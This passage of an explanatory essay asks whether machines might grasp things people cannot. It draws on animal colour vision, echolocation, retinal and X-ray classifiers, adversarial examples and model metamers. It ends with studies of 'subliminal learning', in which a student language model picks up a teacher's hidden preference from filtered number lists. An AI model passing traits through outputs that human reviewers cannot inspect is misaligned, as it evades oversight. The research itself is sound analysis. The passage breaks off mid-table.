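Existing comparisons of machine and human concepts are badly suited to testing whether machines have concepts that people lack. The pictures show objects that people have names for, people write the captions, and the answer most people give counts as correct. If every network in an odd-one-out experiment grouped two pictures by a property that no person had ever noticed, the researchers would record the grouping as a mistake.

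## Whether differences in senses are a good model for differences in thought

Hamming compares sounds that dogs can hear and people cannot with thoughts that people might be unable to think. If the comparison is a good one, studying how senses differ should help us understand how thoughts differ. Biologists know a lot about how senses differ, mostly from experiments on colour vision, and in a few cases researchers have given an animal or a person a new sense.

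In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal senses it. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, then drops and uses touch and warmth to find bare skin. The colours and birdsong of the meadow play no part in its life. *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* gives an evolutionary reason for such narrowness. Sense organs use a lot of energy, so natural selection tends to favour those that pick up what matters to the animal and ignore much of the rest.

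An Umwelt involves three things that can vary independently: the signals that reach an animal, how finely it tells them apart, and the concepts it forms from them. Dogs' ability to hear ultrasound concerns signals, while the claim that there are thoughts humans cannot have concerns concepts.

### Colours that people cannot see

People have three types of cone, the cells in the retina used for colour vision. They respond most strongly to short, medium and long wavelengths of light (roughly blue, green and red). Birds have a fourth type that responds to ultraviolet.

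Suppose a light stimulates n types of cone by the amounts q₁ to qₙ. If we leave brightness aside, a common model of colour vision identifies its colour by the proportions

pᵢ = qᵢ / (q₁ + … + qₙ).

The proportions add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and n types of cone give a colour space of n − 1 dimensions. Human colours fit in a triangle with one corner for each type of cone, while a bird's colours need a tetrahedron, which has four corners.

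Some colours are not in the rainbow because no single wavelength can produce them. Purple, the only one people see, stimulates the blue and red cones but hardly affects the green ones. A bird with four types of cone might see five such colours, including ultraviolet mixed with red and ultraviolet mixed with green.

Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020), in *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, tested whether birds can tell such colours apart. Over three summers in the mountains of Colorado, they set up two stands about a metre apart, each with a saucer and a tube that glowed in a chosen colour. One colour marked sugar solution and the other marked plain water. They kept swapping the positions, so a bird that had only learned where the sugar was would go to the wrong stand. In 19 experiments they recorded more than 6,000 visits.

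In the experiments on colours outside the rainbow, birds that had learned the task chose the sugar colour with an estimated probability of 0.83. When both tubes showed the same colour, the estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The statistical model did not allow values below 0.5, so its estimate for pure guessing would probably be slightly above 0.5. The same-colour control also makes it unlikely that the birds were smelling the sugar or copying one another.

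One pair of colours mixed ultraviolet and green in different proportions. Stoddard and colleagues estimate that both mixtures stimulated the hummingbirds' green cones about equally, so the birds probably told them apart by comparing their green cones with their ultraviolet ones. A person would see only the green part of each mixture. The researchers also estimate that hummingbirds would see about 30% of 965 plumage colours and 35% of 2,350 plant colours as colours that are not in the rainbow, compared with 7% and 19% for people.

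Stoddard and colleagues say that their results are consistent with four-way colour vision but do not prove it. Stronger evidence would come from showing that four pure lights, and no fewer, are enough to match every colour a bird can see. They add that people cannot imagine many of these colours. But the researchers could still represent the colours. They described them mathematically, built lamps that produced them, and correctly predicted that the birds would tell them apart. Hummingbirds detect signals that we cannot and distinguish colours that we cannot, but the experiment gives no evidence that they have any concept we lack.

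### Twelve receptors and poor colour vision

Some species of mantis shrimp have 12 types of colour receptor, covering wavelengths from about 300 to 720 nanometres, or deep ultraviolet to far red. If more types of receptor meant better colour vision, these animals should have the best in the world. By the formula above, 12 types could support a colour space of 11 dimensions, or 12 counting brightness. Scientific American's *Parallels between shrimp and human color vision* reports that scientists wondered whether the animals saw colours we cannot imagine.

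In *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014), Hanne Thoen, Martin How and colleagues tested how well mantis shrimp tell colours apart. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*, they trained between four and seven animals to recognise ten colours. National Geographic's *The mantis shrimp sees like a satellite* (2014) describes the test, in which an animal faced two optical fibres showing different colours and got food for attacking the right one. The two colours differed by between 5 and 100 nanometres in wavelength.

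The animals did surprisingly badly. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) compares their results with those of other animals. The figures below are ranges because each animal does better in some parts of the spectrum than in others.

| Animal | Types of colour receptor | Smallest difference it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis shrimp | 12 | 15–25 nanometres |
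| Honeybee | 3 | 5–20 nanometres |
| Goldfish | 4 | 3–20 nanometres |
| Human | 3 | 1–8 nanometres |

People can tell similar colours apart because the brain compares signals from different types of cone. Yellow and orange light both stimulate the red and green cones, but in different ratios, and a small change in wavelength changes the ratio. Thoen's team suggested that mantis shrimps don't make this comparison. Each of their receptors covers a narrow band of wavelengths, and the pattern of active receptors could identify a colour. Such a system might work quickly, but it would be worse at telling similar colours apart.

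Later experiments suggest this is only part of the explanation. Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, reasoned that an animal using only the barcode would confuse pale colours with grey, because both activate receptors across the spectrum. But their mantis shrimps learned to tell pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. Wang and Marshall then trained animals to take food from a coloured cable tie and ignore two grey ones, and covered the tanks with coloured tents to change the light. Under red light, red and grey ties both reflect little except red, so an animal that registered only which receptors were active should have confused them. The mantis shrimps still chose correctly under red and green light, though they struggled under blue. Wang and Marshall conclude that the animals use both methods. It remains unclear why they tell colours apart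 so poorly with so many receptors.

Unusual eyes do not have to come with unusual processing, either. Justin Marshall, one of Thoen's co-authors, told National Geographic that the mantis shrimp had "a very different way of computing that information". Later that year, *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall, Thoen and colleagues, 2014) reported an unexpected similarity between mantis shrimps and primates. Mantis shrimps work out colours close to the eye and primates do it deeper in the brain, but both use parallel strategies.

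We also can't infer from an animal's receptors which properties it relies on. Mantis shrimp have 12 types of colour receptor but may recognise objects mainly by shape, as the title of *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* indicates. The number of receptors is therefore a poor guide to how an animal uses its vision, and should be a worse guide to which concepts a mind can form.

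### Giving an old brain a new signal

Male squirrel monkeys are red–green colour-blind because they have only two of the three cone pigments. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues gave two colour-blind adults the third pigment. For more than a year before the treatment, the monkeys took a test on a computer screen. A patch of coloured dots appeared in one of three places among grey dots, and a monkey that touched the patch got juice. The monkeys always failed when the patch was a certain blue-green or red-violet.

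The researchers then injected the monkeys' retinas with a virus that carried the human gene for the missing pigment. An estimated 15% to 36% of the green-sensitive cones began to make the pigment. About 20 weeks after the injections, the monkeys began to find the patches, though they needed stronger colours than a female with normal three-pigment vision (about 0.08 on the researchers' scale, compared with less than 0.03). The improvement had lasted more than two years when the paper appeared. Untreated colour-blind monkeys continued to fail the test.

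Another possible explanation was that the treatment had only made the monkeys more sensitive to red light. If so, they would still have confused some colour with grey, but a slightly different one from before. The researchers tested the colours that the monkeys might now have confused with grey, and they could tell those apart from grey too.

Many scientists expected such a treatment to fail in adults, because a brain that does not receive a signal early in life often cannot use it later. Mancuso and colleagues think the monkeys' brains did not need rewiring, since the new ability appeared at about the time the cones were making enough of the pigment. The signal may have used circuits that already compared blue with yellow. Something similar may be possible in people. Achromatopsia disrupts the cones from birth and leaves people completely colour-blind. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity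 after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports that after treatment, two of four children aged 10 to 15 had new signals from their cones in the visual part of the brain.

The monkeys' colour blindness was a limit of their eyes. Their brains could already process colours they had never received, so an animal's mind can handle more than its senses supply. A comparable injection would not help a dog understand prime numbers. The monkeys also used the new signal for a task they already knew, which was finding a coloured patch on a grey background. Mancuso and colleagues say they cannot know whether the monkeys now experience red and green.

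People, unlike monkeys, can report what a new signal is like. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), James Fong, Ren Ng and colleagues created a signal that no ordinary light can produce. The three types of human cone overlap in the wavelengths they respond to, so any light that stimulates the medium-wavelength cones also stimulates at least one of the other types. The researchers mapped the individual cones in a small area of the retina, then aimed a laser almost exclusively at the medium-wavelength ones.

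The five participants described a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. They had to add white light to it to match it with the nearest pure colour. The researchers called the colour "olo", after its coordinates 0, 1, 0 for the long, medium and short cones. John Barbur, a vision scientist, objected that it is only a more saturated green, not a new colour. In either case, scientists could describe the signal exactly before anyone had experienced it. Someone who has never seen olo can understand which cones it stimulates and why no lamp can produce it without knowing what it looks like.

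### What it is like to be a bat

People can even learn to echolocate. In 2021, Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues published the results of a ten-week course that taught 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, to use the echoes of mouth clicks. Over 20 sessions, the participants practised judging the size and orientation of objects, and found their way through virtual mazes using recorded echoes. Both groups improved considerably, and neither age nor blindness limited how fast people learned. Three months later, all the blind participants who answered a survey said their mobility had improved.

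The most famous example of a mind with unfamiliar senses is the bat in Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel argues that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, and that there is presumably something it is like to be a bat. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth, but this only tells them what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thinks studying the bat's brain would not help much, because an experience belongs to a particular point of view, while science tries to describe things in a way that does not depend on one. He concludes that there may be facts no human could ever grasp.

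These would be facts about the bat's experience. The facts that the bat learns about a moth are different, because people can learn them too. For example, sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds has travelled 3.4 metres there and back, and the moth is 1.7 metres away. Zoologists also know how bats use changes in an echo's pitch to detect movement. A person with a microphone and a computer can in principle work out whatever the bat can tell about the moth.

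The philosopher Kathleen Akins argues in *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993) that Nagel gives up on science too early. She examines in detail how a bat's brain processes echoes. Its sonar works only at short range, and much of the processing concerns a few narrow frequency bands, in which an insect's beating wings produce small, regular changes. From these findings we can learn something about the bat's point of view, such as how little of the world it perceives by sonar. Akins argues that we can't know in advance what neuroscience will leave out about the bat's experience, though she does not claim that it will explain everything.

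Nagel mentions in a footnote that some blind people detect objects by sonar, and that knowing what this is like might help someone roughly imagine what a bat's sonar is like. Norman's participants may therefore be a little closer than other people to knowing what it is like. But they hear clicks and echoes with human ears, so we cannot tell how close they are.

If we cannot understand part of a bat's experience, Nagel is right that there are facts we cannot understand. But this would give no reason to expect machines to reach conclusions about the world that we cannot. Nagel's point would apply to machines only if they have experiences, and a machine could detect patterns and draw inferences without having any.

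Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, uses the bat to argue that we may still be able to understand a thing that another creature represents in a way foreign to us. A bat locates a fly by echo and a frog locates it by sight, but both represent the same fly in the same place. In another of his examples, one creature gives the position of a point by two coordinates, while a second locates it just as precisely by repeatedly dividing space into smaller frames.

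This is a good reply to anyone who infers closure merely from differences in the structure of minds, but it helps less in deciding whether anything actually is closed to us. We can tell that the bat and the frog represent the same fly because we can represent it too. If only one kind of mind could represent something, the others could not make the comparison. Vlerick accepts that some things may be closed to people, and denies only that this follows from our having minds of a particular kind.

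He also discusses a colour-blind man who learns which things are red by asking his wife, and so depends on her for every new case. With a textbook and a spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light, the man could work out for himself whether something is red, explain why sunsets are, and predict that a red coat will look almost black under green light. He would still not experience red, but he could do most of what people use the concept for.

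### Tools for thinking

If thinking is like sensing, tools should be able to extend it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis draw this conclusion in *The end of science?*, arguing that people have enlarged the range of what they can think, just as instruments let them detect ultraviolet light. Writing lets people store far more information than a brain can hold. Mathematics and computers let climate scientists model a system that no one could work through in their head. Scientists also rely on one another and on earlier generations.

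They illustrate the danger of judging people by their bare brains with a story about alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and that none has ever travelled near the speed of light or been close to a very massive object. The aliens conclude that such brains will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now understand a good deal about both.

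According to Boudry and colleagues, tools can also improve imaginative access. People often grasp a strange idea by comparing it with a familiar one. Once they are used to the new idea, they can use it to explain something stranger. It was once hard to accept that the planets go round the sun. Isaac Newton made orbits easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired from the top of a high mountain. Centuries later, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. That comparison is misleading in some respects, and students now learn it partly to find out where it fails. Quantum physicists also develop intuitions with practice, and an expert can often feel that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake.

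Boudry and colleagues therefore doubt that science will ever reach a point where further progress is impossible. They think it more likely that each step will take more effort than the last. They do not rule out an abrupt end to inquiry, but they insist that anyone who declares a problem closed to people must show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring us closer to solving it. To know that the problem of consciousness is closed, McGinn would have to understand consciousness, the human mind and the mismatch between them, but his own theory implies that he cannot know all this.

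This demand is fair to McGinn, who names a problem and claims humans will never solve it. It is less fair to Hamming or Wolpert, who could have good reasons to suspect that some thoughts are beyond us even if they cannot identify one.

A sceptic could reply that tools help only a mind that is able to use them. An ultraviolet camera helps people because it produces a picture, which they can already see. A dog would gain nothing from a table of prime numbers. Writing and mathematics help only those who can learn to read and calculate, so if people lacked the mental ability that some theory required, writing things down would not supply it.

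Vlerick expects McGinn to say something like this. On this view, we lack the way of thinking needed to understand consciousness, not the processing power, so no computer, however powerful, will provide the answer. Vlerick answers that tools can change how people think as well as how much they can process. He points out that the philosopher Immanuel Kant believed human minds could conceive of space and time only as absolute. If Kant were right, the theory of relativity would have been unthinkable, but Albert Einstein thought of it with the help of mathematics.

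The example shows that people can learn to think in ways that do not come naturally to them. It does not fully answer the sceptic, because Einstein could learn the mathematics he needed. The history of science includes only tools that some human mind was able to use, so we cannot infer from its successes whether some subjects have no tool that humans could use. The alien anthropologists' prediction would have been right about chimpanzees, but it was wrong about humans because it ignored their ability to build on language and mathematics. Whether this ability has limits is the same question as whether people are universal in more than Turing's sense, and the comparison with the senses does not answer it.

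### What the comparison says about machines

The comparison with the senses gives us reason to suspect that we are missing things we don't know about. Other creatures respond to signals that we miss, and before people had instruments, nothing they could see in a flower hinted at its ultraviolet pattern. But the experiments on hummingbirds, mantis shrimps and monkeys show that we need separate evidence to know how finely an animal tells apart the signals it receives, and none of them establishes anything about the concepts it could form. People have often had a concept of something before they could sense it, as they did with olo. The comparison therefore gives almost no support to the claim that some thoughts are closed to human minds. A dog's failure to grasp prime numbers is better evidence, because the dog lacks a concept rather than a signal.

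The comparison is even weaker for machines, because nearly all their data come from text that people wrote or instruments that people built, and people can read or display those data. A language model trained only on text has, if anything, narrower senses than any animal. Huh and colleagues found that such models still arrange colour words much as people arrange colours, which suggests that a mind's concepts can extend beyond its senses.

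Machines differ from us more in how they combine what they receive than in what they receive. An ultraviolet camera translates a scene point by point, so a person can still examine the pattern. A network that sorts retinal photographs combines the whole image into a single number, which gives a person the answer but doesn't show what in the photograph led to it. The teaching that improved the eye specialists' scores was an attempt to help them see that pattern for themselves, as a camera would have let them do directly.

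The way data are displayed can also hide a pattern that is easy to understand. Suppose a satellite measures four bands of light, each either bright or dark at any given spot, and a certain mineral is present exactly where an even number of the bands are bright. A screen mixes only three colours, so a single picture can show three of the bands. If every combination of bright and dark is equally common, no such picture contains any information about the mineral, because the missing band is as likely to make the total even as odd. Someone who studied each of the four possible pictures on its own would find nothing, while a small network that received all four bands at once could learn the rule.

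But anyone who hears the rule can understand it immediately, because it only requires counting to four and knowing what an even number is, which the person looking at the pictures could already do. A rule that combined thousands of measurements and couldn't be stated briefly would be much harder to understand, even if every measurement were visible to the naked eye.

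## Whether networks detect patterns people cannot see

The simplest way to combine thousands of measurements is to add them up, and this can turn clues that are almost useless one at a time into a reliable test. Suppose we want to sort photographs into two groups, and one measurement, such as the brightness at a certain point, is slightly higher on average in the first group. The difference is 0.03 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so a difference of this size in height would be about two millimetres.)

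Researchers often describe how well a measurement separates two groups by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that a random member of the first group will score higher than a random member of the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores in each group form a bell curve with the same spread, and the two averages lie d standard deviations apart, then

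AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. For d = 0.03, the AUC is about 0.51.

Now add up n measurements like this one, each varying independently of the others within a group. The gap between the average totals is n times as large as before. Chance variations partly cancel out, so the spread of the totals is only √n times as large. The separation is therefore d√n:

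| Measurements added | Separation in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.98 |

Someone looking through the photographs would be unlikely to notice any of these differences. Establishing even one of them with reasonable confidence would take about 9,000 photographs from each group. But a person who had a photograph's 10,000 measurements on paper, and knew which group a higher value of each one suggested, could add them up in just under three hours at one per second. She would get the right answer without being able to see it in the photograph.

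The example depends heavily on the measurements being independent. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of r, the separation can never exceed d/√r, however many measurements we add. With a correlation of only 0.01, that limit is 0.3 and the AUC cannot rise above about 0.58. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a network has to find combinations that do not repeat the same information. Weak cues can therefore be enough in principle, but this does not show whether a particular network relies on them.

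### Men's and women's retinas

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could distinguish men's retinas from women's. It reached an AUC of 0.97, according to *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, and could estimate age to within 3.26 years on average. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They did not show which features of the vessels or disc mattered.

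The eye specialists had to pick the man's retina from a pair. The AUC is the probability of making that choice correctly, so their score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Later studies confirmed that networks have this ability but perform less well on unfamiliar data. Korot and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.93, but its accuracy fell by about eight percentage points, to 78.6%, on photographs from another source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a varied group of patients and reached an AUC of only 0.80.

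People can also do part of the task using measurements that eye specialists already knew how to make. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues combined such measurements and classified the sex of 77.9% of people correctly. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval optic disc, among other differences. However, 76 of the 112 people in the study were men, so always answering "man" would have been right 68% of the time.

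Delavari and colleagues instead took their ideas from a network, examining images that showed what it responded to and listing 14 possible differences between men and women. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on another 400. In men, the blood vessels are longer, branch more, have more junctions and cover more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc is darker.

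None of the five differences requires an unfamiliar concept. The lesson on these differences improved the specialists' scores by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. These results do not establish that the network uses the same five differences, or that they account for all of its success.

### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, even on collections they had not trained on. Radiologists do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

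Gichoya and colleagues looked for a simple explanation by testing how well they could predict race from other information about the patients, and from X-rays they had altered:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
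| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

They also filtered the X-rays to leave only fine texture. The radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. When the X-rays were instead shrunk to four pixels by four, the predictions remained better than chance. A person can see sixteen grey squares, so sharper vision cannot be the whole explanation. The networks had also trained on thousands of filtered or shrunken X-rays labelled with the patient's race, while the radiologists had no such training.

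One result suggests that illness plays a larger part than the table implies. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. This may be because diagnoses had been helping the other networks, or because balancing the data left fewer X-rays to learn from.

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible. Covering up any one part of the X-ray made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of it was almost as good as the whole. If the information came from thousands of independent weak cues spread across the picture, then by the formula above, using a ninth of them would cut the separation to a third, and an AUC of 0.97 would fall to about 0.73. The different parts of an X-ray must therefore largely repeat the same information, as they would if race were associated with something that affects the whole picture.

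The way technicians take and process X-rays could have this effect. In 2024, William Lotter reported that technical settings influence networks trained to predict race from two widely used collections of chest X-rays, and that this partly reflects biases in the original clinical data. Networks have learned similar shortcuts before. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 but had learned to recognise the institution an image came from.

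Differences in machine settings are unlikely to be the full explanation. Gichoya's networks still worked when all their training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, and they also worked on other kinds of scan. But settings can differ from patient to patient even on the same machine, so these checks do not rule this explanation out. If settings do explain much of the result, the networks had found a pattern in how hospitals treat people, which a radiologist could probably see if told to look at the framing and contrast instead of the lungs.

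Whatever the explanation, the retinal and X-ray networks were both trained to predict categories that people had invented and recorded. They found evidence people had missed, which is different from having a concept people lack.

### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. This can happen because small changes to many weak cues add up. If someone shifts each of the 10,000 measurements in a photograph from the first group by 0.03 standard deviations towards the second, no single change is visible, but the total moves by three of its own standard deviations, the whole distance between the two groups.

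Many researchers thought of adversarial examples as bugs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that networks were responding to real patterns in the data. They tested this as follows:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and pick another category at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
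3. Label it "cat", and do the same with the rest of the collection.
4. Train a new network on this collection alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs that nobody has altered.

To a person, the new collection would look like photographs with the wrong labels. Yet the new network trained on it did well on ordinary photographs. It could not have learned this from the visible dogs and cats, because their labels were random. In a harder version, the wrong label depended on the right one, so that all the dogs might be labeled as cats. Training on the visible shapes then pushed the network toward wrong answers, but it still learned something useful from the alterations.

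Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns responsible non-robust features. Suppose there are two categories, with y = 1 for one and y = −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x, measured from its average. The feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over all pictures. This means that the feature tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every picture:

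E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0,

where δ is any change below some agreed size. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

Ilyas and colleagues describe such features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans, but a brittle property can be easy to understand. Adding one to a whole number always changes whether it is odd or even, yet children understand the difference. The features in their experiment may well be hard to understand, but brittleness does not explain why.

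In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues replied with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Ilyas's networks had learned from labelled categories. Li's team tested networks that learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts. Non-robust features were of little use to these networks, while ordinary features remained useful. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one way of learning. The patterns did help to classify new photographs, so they are not imaginary, but this result makes them less likely to be an important part of the visible world that people happen to miss.

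Some adversarial examples may involve no pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and so provide no information about the images.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner offers a third possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Predictive features that people find meaningless may be artefacts of the way a system gathers or processes its data. The bright spots of lens flare, for example, are really in the photograph and carry information about where the sun was, but anyone who took them for objects in the sky would be mistaken. Buckner argues that we need a theory of such artefacts before we can decide which to discard and which to use. If he is right, whether a network's feature is "real" may have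 no simple answer, and a scientist who found such a feature would have to ask what produced it.

People are also somewhat sensitive to adversarial changes. Buckner describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given them. They did much better than chance on most of the images, though many of these looked odd. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested much subtler changes. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered towards different categories, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more than half the time, even when the alteration was too small to notice.

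So a change that people cannot consciously detect may still slightly affect how they see a picture. The effect on a network is far larger, and can make it switch from one category to another with high confidence. At least some of the difference between human and machine vision is therefore in how much weight each gives to a cue, not in whether it registers the cue.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

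Two lights with different wavelengths can look the same to people. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers and use them to learn which differences human vision does not detect. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They chose a layer of a network, recorded its activations for a photograph, and then searched for a different image that produced almost the same activations. The layers after it then respond to both images in almost the same way.

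*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the results of Feather's team, which used more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort the matching images into 16 categories. People could recognise some images made from the early layers, but those made from the later layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. The same happened with networks that recognise spoken words. Training networks to resist adversarial changes improved people's recognition more than anything else the team tried, but people still did worse than the networks.

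If a network represented dogs much as we do, any image it treated as identical to a photograph of a dog should look like a dog to us. Metamers that look like noise to us are therefore good evidence that these networks and people ignore different features of an image. They are weaker evidence that the networks detect more than we do, because a person can easily tell the photograph from the noise and the network cannot.

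Later work suggests that the strangest metamers reflect the quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that images made from the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable. But when the search switched between several networks every few steps, so that the image had to work for all of them, it could produce natural-looking images that people recognised. This fits the hypothesis Pierucci and colleagues describe, that features shared by many networks are more likely to match the human brain.

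Results also depend on the search method, because a network treats an enormous number of images as equivalent and each method finds only some of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images as different as possible from the original. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. Unrecognisable metamers therefore do not mean that everything a late layer responds to is unrecognisable.

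### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any answers that contained something other than numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was "owl" much more often than before the training. The effect also appeared in similar experiments with computer code and written reasoning.

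A person reading the lists would find no mention of owls. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the student started from a different model. This suggests that the lists don't contain a general code for owls that models can read and people cannot, since any sufficiently capable model should have been able to learn from one.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its tendency to write a certain number is a + 2b, its preference for owls is a, and both weights start at zero. Raising a to 1 gives the teacher its preference for owls and also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. The student starts with the same zero weights and is trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write the number. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that tendency, so b rises twice as much as a. The student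 stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, where a + 2b = 1. Its preference for owls has risen to 0.2, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

In a different model, where the liking for owls is 2a − b, the same training leaves that liking at 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The number itself has nothing to do with owls. It affects the first student's liking for them only because the same weight happens to control both.

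Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the training text. If the student starts from the same weights and learns to match those outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

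ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from a different model, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated outputs, is a poor example of a machine perceiving something that people cannot. The trait passes reliably only when the two models share the same or a closely matched base model. People who examine the outputs closely cannot identify the trait, but a student with a different base model generally does not pick it up either.

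### What later experiments changed

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how the trait passes from teacher to student. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The researchers found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a single steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. They could also predict which animal preferences would pass to students. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to like those animals from numbers either.

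According to Blank and colleagues, the vector has two kinds of effect. Some depend on its meaning, such as more talk about cats. Others are accidents of how a particular model works, such as a slight change in the odds of certain numbers. Filtering the lists removes the first kind but leaves the second, and a student with the same accidents can recover the vector from them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives further evidence. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened subliminal learning, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Hadley and Gultepe take this to mean that structures in the weights with no meaning of their own are crucial to it.

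The trait a student model picks up may be less precise than its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours and found that students' liking also rose for items related to the teacher's favourite, such as similar animals or cities in the same region. It often rose more for these related items than for the favourite itself.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. After training, one model named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, but only when its opening instructions said it was Qwen, as they had during training. With no opening instructions, it named wolves about 13% of the time. Nief and colleagues found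 no effect when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

That conclusion now looks too strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work by Lawrence Feng, who found the effect with LoRA additions of every size after adjusting the speed of training and the amount of data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced it by training all of a model's weights.

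Tang and colleagues found that the teacher and student do not need to share a starting point, which is a more serious problem for the original account. They used small models from two openly available families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students came to like the chosen animal more than every student in a comparison group trained on ordinary numbers did. The last column gives the typical rise in preference for the animal among those students only.

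| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
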